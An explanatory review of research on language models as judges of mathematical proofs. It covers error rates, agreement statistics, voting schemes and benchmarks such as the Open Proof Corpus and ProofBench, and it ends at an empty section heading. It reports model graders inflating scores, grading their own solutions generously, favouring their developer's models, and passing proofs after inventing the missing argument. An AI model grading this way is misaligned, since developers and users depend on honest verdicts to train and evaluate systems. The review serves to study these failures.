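# How well language models judge mathematical proofs, including their own

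## What makes a proof valid and how its judges are scored

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement follows necessarily from things its readers already accept. Mathematicians write nearly all proofs in prose mixed with formulas, and other mathematicians read them to decide whether they are valid. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge some proofs too. Developers use the models' verdicts to grade benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), to reward other models during training and to choose among candidate proofs. Some researchers also use the models to look for mistakes in papers.

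Problems with a numerical answer are easier to mark than proofs, because a program can compare the answer with a known one. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and that many proof problems have no final answer. A person or model therefore has to read the argument. Experimenters test how well a model does this by comparing its verdicts with those of expert mathematicians. This requires a standard of validity and a way of scoring the judge, meaning the model or person who gives the verdict.

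### Natural-language and formal proofs

In a natural-language proof, one written in ordinary mathematical prose, authors often omit the justification, or warrant, for a step when they think it is easy to infer. According to Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, the reader then has to notice that the step needs a warrant, work out which one the author had in mind, and decide whether it is mathematically sound.

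The steps an author may omit from a proof depend on the audience. A research paper can use in one line a theorem whose proof fills a book, while a student who did the same in an examination might get no marks. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston recalled that as a graduate student he learned which facts a field takes as known by looking at what other papers quote without proof, and by asking people.

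Weber (2008) watched eight research mathematicians judge arguments in number theory and fill in missing warrants. Of the 225 assertions whose validity was open to question, they accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not settle six. They accepted the other 77 after hesitating and then finding a reason. Only 15 of those reasons were complete sub-proofs. Another 33 were informal arguments, and 19 were checks on examples, which cannot establish a general claim. The remaining ten fitted no category.

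A formal proof leaves nothing for the reader to supply. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives the definition that goes back to David Hilbert: a proof is a list of formal statements in which every entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, one of the form "A" and one of the form "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article in strict accordance with this definition. Programs called proof assistants make something close to it practical. In Lean, the best known of them, the following line states and proves that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

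`theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩`

Here h stands for an assumed proof of "p and q". Everything after := is the proof, which takes the right half of h and then the left half. If the author swapped the halves, Lean would report an error, because the left half of h proves p where the theorem requires q. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every inference this way, however long the proof. A person still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the informal theorem.

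Converting a prose proof into this form takes a great deal of work. Thurston wrote that the standard of completeness a working computer program requires is "a couple of orders of magnitude" higher than mathematicians' standard for valid proofs. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) reports that mathematicians had formalised few proofs because doing so takes an exceptionally fine grasp of every detail. Language models have since begun to write formal proofs, guided by error messages from the proof assistant, but people and models still write most of their proofs in prose.

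Philosophers disagree about how prose proofs relate to formal ones. The standard view, as Tanswell (2024) calls it in *Mathematical Rigour and Informal Proof*, is that rigour means formal, logical rigour, so a good prose proof is one that a patient expert could formalise. Tanswell himself thinks that several models of informal proof each explain part of what mathematicians mean by rigour. Experiments on language models mostly avoid this dispute by counting a proof as valid if expert graders accepted it, but researchers must still choose a threshold for acceptance. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, counted an olympiad solution as correct only if it earned all seven points.

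### False lemmas, circular arguments and gaps

A lemma is an auxiliary statement on the way to the main result, and a proof can fail because one of its lemmas is false. Take the claim that no group of order 12 is simple. A group is a set with an operation that behaves like the composition of symmetries, and its order is the number of its elements. A group is simple if its only normal subgroups (subgroups of an especially symmetrical kind) are the whole group and the subgroup with one element. Here is a short argument for the claim:

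> By Lagrange's theorem, a group of order 12 has a subgroup of order 6. This subgroup has index 2, so it is normal. So no group of order 12 is simple.

The conclusion is true. A subgroup of index 2 contains half the group's elements, and every such subgroup is normal. The error is in the proof's opening sentence. By Lagrange's theorem, the order of any subgroup divides the order of the group, but a subgroup need not exist for every divisor. A4, the group of the 12 even permutations of four objects, has no subgroup of order 6. Such a subgroup would contain half of A4, so it would have to contain the square of every element. Eight elements of A4 cycle three objects and leave the fourth in place, and each is the square of its own inverse. The subgroup would therefore have to contain all eight, but it has only six elements. A judge who checks only whether the conclusion is true, or whether the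 argument looks familiar, will accept this proof.

Circular arguments assume what they set out to prove. Suppose a student wants to show that n is even whenever n² is even, and writes: "Since n² is even, n² = 2k for some k. So n = √(2k), which is even. So n is even." Every line is true, but √(2k) is n, so the student has assumed the theorem by asserting that √(2k) is even. A correct proof supposes instead that n is odd. Then n = 2m + 1 for some integer m, so n² = 4m² + 4m + 1, which is odd. One of Weber's mathematicians immediately rejected an argument about multiples of 3 for the same fault, saying "you're assuming the conclusion."

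A gap is a missing justification for a step that may well be correct. A common example is exchanging a limit with an infinite sum. The number e is the limit of (1 + 1/n)ⁿ as n grows. If one multiplies out the power, the term with index k tends to 1/k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers up to k. The sum of all the numbers 1/k! is indeed e, but concluding this directly from the limits of the terms leaves a gap. The step replaces the limit of a sum with the sum of the limits, and the two can differ. For example, if an infinite row of boxes holds a single coin, in box number n, the total is 1 for every n, so its limit is 1. Yet any particular box is empty once n has passed it, so the limits for the separate boxes add up to 0. The exchange is safe if each term has a bound that does not depend on n and these bounds have a finite sum. In the argument about e, the numbers 1/k! are themselves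 such bounds, and one sentence saying so closes the gap.

Lean would reject all three arguments. Its version of Lagrange's theorem only gives a fact about the size of a subgroup the author already has, so the author could not use it to obtain a new one. Asserting that √(2k) is even would leave the original goal unproved. Using a library theorem to exchange a limit and a sum requires a proof of the bounding condition. Readers of prose proofs will agree about the false lemma and the circular argument once someone points them out, but they may disagree about the gap, because a specialist who has made the same exchange many times may see nothing missing.

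### How far mathematicians agree

Mathematicians have a reputation for agreeing about which proofs are valid. Inglis and Alcock tested this in 2012 by showing six short arguments to 12 research-active mathematicians at Loughborough University in England. Four were purported proofs that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n.

| Argument | Judged valid | Judged invalid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 divides n: muddled cases and false algebra | 0 | 12 |
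| 3 divides n: by contradiction, with awkward wording | 7 | 5 |
| 3 divides n: from "n·n is a multiple of 3" straight to "n is a multiple of 3" | 5 | 7 |
| 3 divides n: begins by writing n as 3m | 0 | 12 |
| The integral of 1/x is ln(x) + c: by taking a limit | 6 | 6 |
| Infinitely many primes have the form 4k + 1: rests on a false lemma | 0 | 12 |

All 12 mathematicians rejected the arguments with clear mistakes. One of these assumed its own conclusion. Another, about primes, relied on the lemma that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does too. The lemma fails for 21 = 3 × 7, since 3 and 7 both leave remainder 3, although the theorem about primes is true. The mathematicians split almost evenly on the other three arguments. One of these jumps from n·n to n without stating the standard fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the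 factors. A reader who takes this fact for granted sees a complete proof, while a reader who considers it nearly the whole theorem sees a proof with most of the work missing.

A panel of 12 is small, so Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, put the argument about the integral of 1/x to 109 research-active mathematicians. The argument starts from the formula for the integral of xᵏ, which fails only at k = −1, and lets k approach −1. This step exchanges a limit and an integral, which is legitimate here, but the author doesn't justify it. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, report that 29 of the 109 (27%) called the argument valid and the other 80 called it invalid. Half of the applied mathematicians accepted it, compared with 17% of the pure mathematicians.

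Some of the 29 participants who had accepted the argument might have overlooked the exchange. To find out, the researchers told all the participants that a mathematician had objected to the exchange and asked whether the criticism was reasonable. More than 80% of both those who had accepted the argument and those who had rejected it said it was. But 24 of the 29 said the objection did not make the argument invalid, compared with only 24% of those who had rejected it.

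Mathematicians agree more about typical proofs than about the argument about 1/x, which is a hard case by design. In a later survey, 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They were divided over one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they strongly agreed that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) likewise found broad agreement among mathematicians on how to explain what a proof is.

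Disputes also arise in research mathematics. Drawing on 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals, Greiffenhagen found that referees sometimes disagree about whether an argument has substantial gaps, and so about whether it is a proof. The editors valued peer review but did not regard it as a guarantee of correctness. In the best-known example, Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, reported a gap in a long series of papers by Shinichi Mochizuki. A journal published the papers anyway, but *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* recounts that publication did not settle the dispute.

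The type of error therefore matters when scoring a language model against human verdicts. A model that accepts a proof with a false lemma is wrong, but one that accepts a proof with a gap the graders considered too wide may have applied a laxer standard that some mathematicians share.

### The two error rates

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can accept an invalid proof (a false acceptance) or reject a valid one (a false rejection). Experimenters measure these errors on separate groups of proofs. Most papers call the acceptance rate on valid proofs the true positive rate (TPR). The rejection rate on invalid proofs is usually called the true negative rate (TNR).

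These names treat a valid proof as the "positive" case, but some papers do the reverse. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a system for locating errors in proofs, treats an incorrect proof as positive, so its "false negative" is an invalid proof that the judge accepted. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) also treats the flawed proof as positive. For Huang and colleagues, a "false negative" is a valid proof that the judge rejected. Their false-negative rate measures the opposite mistake from the rate in the other two papers, so these rates can't be compared directly.

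To rank judges, researchers often combine the two rates into one number, the balanced F1:

balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the TPR and TNR, so it is low if either rate is low. A judge that accepts everything has a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 0%. The ordinary average is 50%, which looks like partial success, but the balanced F1 is 0. A judge that accepts 80% of valid proofs and rejects 70% of invalid ones scores about 75%. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of competition proofs with every step marked, warns that this measure differs from the ordinary F1 score used in machine learning, which combines the TPR with the share of accepted items that are truly positive.

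In *FaithSieve*, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 read 153 correct and 197 incorrect olympiad proofs once each. It accepted 120 of the correct ones (78%) and rejected 189 of the incorrect ones (96%), which gives a balanced F1 of 86%. It made 33 false rejections and 8 false acceptances.

A judge may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. With the full *FaithSieve* system, the same model gave the wrong verdict or misplaced the first error on 65 of the 350 proofs. On 43 of those 65, it gave the right verdict but pointed to the wrong step.

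### How much an acceptance is worth

The two error rates measure how often a judge is wrong about proofs already known to be valid or invalid. But a user whose judge has accepted a proof wants to know how likely that proof is to be valid. This probability also depends on the base rate, the share of valid proofs among those the judge reads.

If the earlier judge, who accepts 80% of valid proofs and rejects 70% of invalid ones, grades 100 proofs of which 10 are valid, the judge accepts 8 valid proofs and 27 invalid ones. Only 23% of the 35 accepted proofs are valid. If 50 of the 100 proofs are valid, the same judge accepts 40 valid and 15 invalid proofs, so 73% of the accepted ones are valid. A model that seems trustworthy on student exercises, most of them correct, may therefore be nearly useless for sifting attempts at an open problem.

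Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, turn this into a measure of cost. Suppose that an expert reads every proof the judge accepts. If p is the share of valid proofs, the number of proofs that the expert must read for each valid one found is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p × TPR)

For the judge above, with one valid proof in ten, this comes to about 4.4. Accepting every valid proof while still rejecting only 70% of the invalid ones would lower the figure to 3.7. Rejecting 95% of the invalid proofs while still accepting 80% of the valid ones would lower it to about 1.6. When valid proofs are rare, the expert spends most of their time on false acceptances. Nie and colleagues therefore limit false rejections, to avoid losing the few valid proofs, and then look for the judge that rejects the most invalid ones.

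Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show this. With ten valid proofs in 100, the judge in the example is right 71 times, while a judge that rejects every proof without reading it is right 90 times.

### Agreement between grades

Many competitions award points, usually from 0 to 7, and judges of those proofs are scored on how closely their grades follow the experts' grades. Raw agreement misleads in the same way as accuracy. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) includes a test on 435 proofs, of which experts passed only 94. A judge that failed every proof would agree with the experts 78% of the time.

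Kappa statistics correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the judge assigned the same mix of grades at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the judge who fails every proof scores 0.

Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual choice for point scales, also accounts for the size of each disagreement by squaring the difference between the two grades, so a difference of seven points counts 49 times as much as a difference of one. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference to the average expected by chance. Suppose an expert gives four proofs the grades 0, 0, 7 and 7, and one judge gives them 1, 0, 6 and 7. The average squared difference is 0.5, the average expected by chance is 21.5, and kappa is 0.98. A second judge gives 0, 7, 7 and 7, which matches the expert exactly on three proofs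 instead of two but awards full marks to a proof the expert graded 0. The average squared difference is now 12.25, the average expected by chance is 24.5, and kappa is only 0.50.

Ospanov and colleagues cite 0.70 as an acceptable level for automated scoring in education, though not as a universal rule. Two experts who graded the study's olympiad solutions reached 0.76.

### Several readings of one proof

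Language models can give different verdicts on the same proof in different runs, and users can exploit this by asking for several readings. Under the unanimity rule, also known as pessimistic verification, a proof passes only if every reading accepts it. Because a subtle flaw is easy to miss, one reading that finds it is enough to reject the proof.

Suppose eight independent readings of a proof each have a 30% chance of catching a certain flaw. The chance that all eight miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so a rule that accepts the proof only if all eight readings do would catch the flaw about 94% of the time. A majority vote would do worse than a single reading, because five or more of the eight would catch the flaw only about 6% of the time. But requiring unanimity also rejects more valid proofs. If each reading wrongly rejects a valid proof 5% of the time, all eight accept it only about 66%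 of the time (0.95⁸).

Huang and colleagues also found in practice that majority voting barely changed their results, while the unanimity rule improved them steadily as they added readings. In their most efficient version, the model reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof if any reading raises an objection. They tested this version on 1,000 graded olympiad solutions with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The share of invalid proofs it rejected rose from about 66% to 82%, while the share of valid proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 85%.

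Part of that fall may come from mistakes by the human graders. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that the graders had passed and that the larger model GPT-5 had rejected under this procedure. They judged that GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed in nine proofs and a minor one in another nine, and that its objections to the other two were baseless. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. How much harm the unanimity rule does therefore depends heavily on how often the judge invents errors.

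The arithmetic also overstates the benefit of extra readings, because the readings are not independent. A model can miss the same flaws on every run, and different models can miss them too. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of catching each flaw in one half of all flaws and always misses the other half. A single reading still catches 30% on average, but eight readings catch only about 50% instead of 94%. False rejections can cluster in the same way. If the model rejects the same 5% of valid proofs on every run, eight readings reject no more valid proofs than one. Nie and colleagues sampled up to 64 verdicts per proof from gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that they chose because it was fairly weak. As they added verdicts, the rejection rate on invalid proofs rose at first and then levelled off. With false rejections held to 5%, voting rejected only 38% of the invalid proofs in their set of Putnam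 competition problems.

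## Olympiad proofs marked right or wrong: the Open Proof Corpus

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) sets six proof problems a year. Within hours after the 2025 problems were released, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave them to several language models. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 11 models, some of them added later, each of which made four attempts at each problem. Four graders, two for each problem, marked the 264 solutions out of seven points. All four had been on a national olympiad team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the 11 averaged 2.0 or less.

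The researchers also tried replacing the human graders with models. They used o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic to mark the same solutions, and gave each model the graders' marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a graded solution. The table shows the average totals for seven of the 11 models.

| Author of the solutions | Human graders | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 | o4-mini |
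|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 2.0 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

Averaged over all 11 models, the human graders gave 4.6 points, while o3-mini gave 18.7 and Claude 3.7 gave 17.5. The inflation was greatest when o3-mini marked its own solutions, which it scored about 22 times as high as the human graders did. According to Petrov and colleagues, the model graders frequently awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning. o3-mini also misranked the models, giving its highest total to QwQ, a model from the Chinese developer Qwen that the human graders had placed near the bottom. The researchers suspect that presentation played a part. QwQ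 often wrote simple, easy-to-follow attempts, whereas the two models that o3-mini marked lowest tended to offer several solutions at once or set them out chaotically.

o4-mini's grades averaged 9.4, much closer to the human ones, but they favoured OpenAI's models. It gave the four OpenAI models about 8.5 points more than the human graders did, and the other seven about 2.8 points more. Petrov and colleagues concluded that this bias made o4-mini unsuitable as the only grader. They also noticed that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions, so o4-mini may have been rewarding clarity rather than recognising solutions from related models.

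### Thirteen graders and 5,062 proofs

In June 2025 much the same team released a far larger collection, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), and reached a more favourable conclusion about models as judges. The corpus contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. Thirteen graders with the same kind of olympiad background marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification.

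A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least five points out of seven, so the graders forgave small calculation slips and missing edge cases that were easy to settle. They failed proofs that called a step trivial when it was not, left out heavy algebra, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or cited a theorem that nobody could find online. Graders could abstain, or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

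After the first several hundred proofs, the graders also saw a summary by o4-mini that listed up to four possible faults but gave no verdict. They reported that the summaries helped them find errors faster and more reliably. The summaries might also have biased the graders towards o4-mini's verdicts, making it look like a better judge than it was. The researchers compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the graders' before and after the summaries were introduced, and found no significant difference. This offers some indirect reassurance, but the two batches contained different proofs. Showing the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a stronger test.

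Two graders independently read about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If their errors are independent, each grader is wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is about 0.905. Most disagreements arose because one grader had missed an error. In the dispute over the integral of 1/x, by contrast, mathematicians saw the same gap and disagreed about whether it mattered.

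### How often the models agreed with the graders

The researchers held back 292 proofs and asked models to judge them without a reference solution. They compared a single reading with a majority vote over five readings. The results below include GPT-5 and Grok-4, which they added in a later version of the paper.

| Judge | Agreement, one reading | Agreement, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
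| Grok-4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B (trained on the corpus) | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.7% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Dekoninck and colleagues describe the best models as near-human judges. GPT-5, using the majority of five votes, agreed with a human grader about as often as another human did, although the human figure comes from a different and larger set of proofs. The margins of error run from about 3.5 points for the best models to more than 5 for the weakest, so the order of the top few is uncertain. Majority voting added 1.5 points for GPT-5 and more than 4 for Claude Sonnet 4 and the trained judge, but nothing for GPT-4.1. All these models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by stronger ones.

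To explain why models did so much better here than on the USAMO solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment covered only six problems, used older judges and asked for points instead of a yes or no. They had also put more work into their own instructions to the judges. The quality of the proofs probably mattered too. The USAMO solutions had earned very few points, so a lenient judge had many chances to give too many. In the corpus, 43% of the proofs are correct, so a lenient judge makes fewer mistakes.

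The researchers also broke down the results of four judges by which model had written the proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the graders on 79% of its own proofs, o4-mini on 81% and o3, another OpenAI model, on 77%. All three did better on proofs by each of the other models. The fourth judge, Qwen3-235B, agreed with the graders on 84% of its own proofs and did worse on proofs by some of the other models. The margins of error are about five points either way, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. Dekoninck and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes, but the agreement rates alone don't show whether the models passed their own invalid proofs or rejected their own valid ones.

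### The judge trained on the corpus

OPC-R1-8B is a small model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it from DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 1,733 proofs from the corpus, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. When five votes decided each verdict, the training raised its agreement with the human verdicts from 71% to 88%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Most of this gain disappeared on different material. On 560 solutions to problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, the trained judge reached 77.0% with five votes, compared with 72.4% for the untrained model and 85.1% for o4-mini.

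In an experiment at NVIDIA, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on the same corpus (*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*). On 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, the share of accepted proofs that were valid rose from 23% to 54%. On a set of solutions to hard problems with numerical answers, half of them correct, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer went from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. The researchers suspect that the model mainly learned to notice missing justifications and to set a better threshold for accepting proofs, and did not become much better at following the mathematics.

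Some of the corpus's creators later avoided using small models to judge open-ended proofs. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, a study of proof style, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) write that judging such proofs reliably requires the strongest models, which would have been too expensive at their scale. They therefore chose problems with known final answers, whose proofs are easier to judge.

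### Repeated runs and different prompts

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, questioned whether judging proofs requires the strongest models. In April 2026 they compared two leading models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller ones that anyone can download (two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss and two of Qwen3.5). The models judged olympiad proofs from three collections that human experts had graded. In the two collections graded out of seven, only full marks counted as correct, so a proof with a small slip that would pass in the Open Proof Corpus counted as incorrect.

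The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the acceptance rate on valid proofs and the rejection rate on invalid ones. It ranged from 76.6% for the smaller Qwen3.5 to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also gave each judge the same proof and prompt three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The small models trailed by up to 25 points on this measure. Consistency does not guarantee quality, since a judge that rejects everything is perfectly consistent. But if a judge's verdict changes from run to run, a user who runs it only once cannot know whether another run would have reversed the verdict.

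Nearly all of the gap in accuracy came from false acceptances. The small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. When Naik and colleagues read the verdicts, they found two typical failures. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty inference and endorsed it, and sometimes it invented the argument that the proof lacked and then passed the proof. Mathematicians also fill in missing steps as they read, but in the paper's example the missing step was a core part of the proof.

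The wording of the prompt made a large difference to every model. One of the three prompts told the judge to check each step and to accept a proof only if every step was rigorously justified. With this prompt, false acceptances nearly vanished for most models, but so many valid proofs failed that the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 fell by 27 points. Mahdavi and colleagues had seen the same effect with gpt-oss-120b on their 204 competition proofs:

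| Prompt | Valid proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| From the Open Proof Corpus | 99% | 46% |
| Strict, step by step | 45% | 94% |

Both rows use the same model and proofs. A published error rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and the same model may have a very different error rate with another prompt.

Naik and colleagues made use of this sensitivity. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write and refine prompts to help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 invalid proofs. The agent produced 12 prompts, each telling the judge to read the proof in a different way. One has the judge look for a counterexample to every lemma. Another uses the habit of filling gaps by having the judge try to repair the proof and reject it if it needed repair. For all but a few of the 140 proofs, at least one prompt led the model to the error,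 while the strictest prompt alone did so for 108. Another model, GPT-5 Mini, compiled the reference list of errors after seeing correct solutions, and the researchers checked 15 of its annotations themselves.

Applying the unanimity rule to these 12 prompts would have rejected too many valid proofs, because a single prompt could reject more than a third of them. A second search for a better balance led to a procedure in which the model reads the proof five times with a general prompt and once with each of seven specialised ones, and accepts it if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one of the collections, this raised the smaller Qwen3.5's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. The procedure did better than 12 readings with the best single prompt and better than one long prompt that combined all the instructions, and its varied prompts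 made the errors less correlated.

With this procedure the small models came close to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on one collection the smaller Qwen3.5 overtook both. But the small models had 12 readings of each proof, and the researchers did not give the two leading models the same help. The experiment shows that a small model can be made into a much better judge, but it leaves open whether strong models would keep their advantage if both got the same number of readings.

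### Limits of a single agreement rate

A judge can often agree with human graders without understanding the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on the test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus with a rule that takes a few lines of code. The rule marks a proof correct if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains three hyphens in a row. It marks every other proof incorrect. The rule agreed with the human graders 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with three hyphens. A very small classifier working from a numerical summary of each text reached 75%, above Claude Sonnet 4. The stronger judges may not have used such cues, but their scores on this test can't rule out that they did.

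Agreement also doesn't distinguish between accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones. If 43 of 100 proofs are valid, as in the corpus as a whole, a judge that accepts all the valid proofs and ten invalid ones agrees with the graders 90% of the time. So does a judge that rejects all the invalid proofs and ten valid ones. If only five of the 100 proofs were valid and the judges kept the same error rates, the first judge's agreement would fall to about 83% and the second's would rise to about 99%.

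Mahdavi and colleagues ran into this problem when they used GPT-5 to grade attempts by gpt-oss-120b at two hard USAMO problems. All 48 attempts contained critical errors. GPT-5 rejected 41 of them, an agreement rate of 85%, which matches Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the corpus. It accepted the other seven, and neither providing a reference solution nor taking a majority vote over five readings solved the problem.

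## Olympiad proofs marked out of seven: ProofBench and IMO-GradingBench

Olympiad graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, so they have to decide how much an incomplete argument is worth. Under right-or-wrong grading, a proof with one missing case would get the same mark as one with no valid steps. Researchers who ask models to grade on the 7-point scale often supply a reference solution (a known correct proof) and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn or lose points. The model can then compare the argument with one that works, instead of relying only on its own understanding of the problem.

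### The ProofBench grades

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofBench to find out which of these aids help. It contains 435 solutions to 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the USAMO, the Putnam and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one solution to every problem.

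Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, working from the reference solutions. One USAMO problem, for example, is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. Its scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case, two for showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x, two for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers, and two for proving that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots. A solution with a flaw in that last proof can earn at most five points. The experts who reviewed the schemes considered about 85% of them reasonable and high-quality.

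Three experts with experience of the Putnam or national olympiads then graded the solutions. They used the scheme as a guide, but had instructions to credit valid approaches it did not cover. Two experts independently graded 41% of the solutions, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts could also consult a model's assessment, which may have brought some of their grades closer to those of the models being tested.

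### What improves a judge's grades

Ma and colleagues scored each judge by its mean absolute error, the average distance in points between its grade and the experts' grade. They first varied the model and the material it saw:

| Judge | Neither aid | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
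| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. Once a judge had the scheme, adding the reference improved only o3, and most of the differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error. Adding the reference raised the average grade each of the six judges gave. This helped o3, which had been slightly too harsh with the scheme alone, but made most of the others too generous.

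Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, found something similar when they needed a cheap judge to provide rewards while training a small model to write proofs. Giving OpenAI's gpt-oss models a reference solution as well as the marking scheme slightly increased their errors, so the team left it out. They measured these errors against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, which they had found to be consistent with human judgement.

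Part of the scheme's benefit in ProofBench comes from the experiment's design, because the judges saw the same schemes as the experts. With no scheme, o3's error was 1.33, and with the experts' scheme it was 0.96. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference and a newly generated scheme, its error was 1.16 or 1.20, depending on which model had written the scheme. A new scheme therefore produced between a third and a half of the improvement. The rest came from knowing how these graders had divided up the points.

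Without the reference or the scheme, o3 overgraded mainly bad proofs, giving solutions that the experts had graded 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. It called one solution to a 2022 Putnam problem "essentially correct" and gave it 7 points. With both aids, it identified that the solution relied on an inequality that fails in some cases, and gave it 1 point. Ma and colleagues read the 20 solutions on which the two versions of the judge disagreed most, and found that 80% looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental logical error.

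The best instructions depended on the model. o3 did best with flexible instructions that let it match an alternative argument to equivalent steps in the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme literally, as did gpt-oss-20b in tests by Qu and colleagues. Splitting the work into stages helped less. Asking the judge to decide whether the proof was correct and list its mistakes before grading it reduced o4-mini's grading error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Having a judge criticise and revise its own assessment made little difference.

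Finally, they ran o3 five times on each solution and took the median grade. This reduced the error to 0.926, from an average of 0.98 for a single run. They named the resulting judge, which uses both aids and the flexible instructions, ProofGrader.

About 78% of ProofGrader's grades were within one point of the experts'. The others were too high about as often as too low. ProofGrader gave too many points to solutions that resembled the marking scheme in structure but had a false central claim, and sometimes treated a fatal error as a missing explanation. It gave too few to solutions that restarted with a correct proof after a failed attempt, because it deducted points for the abandoned attempt.

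The error also depends on the solutions being graded. When Ma and colleagues had ProofGrader mark attempts by two much weaker models on 36 of the problems, its error fell to 0.43. The experts had given about 70% of those attempts zero points, and attempts that poor are easy to grade.

### Choosing the best of 16 proofs

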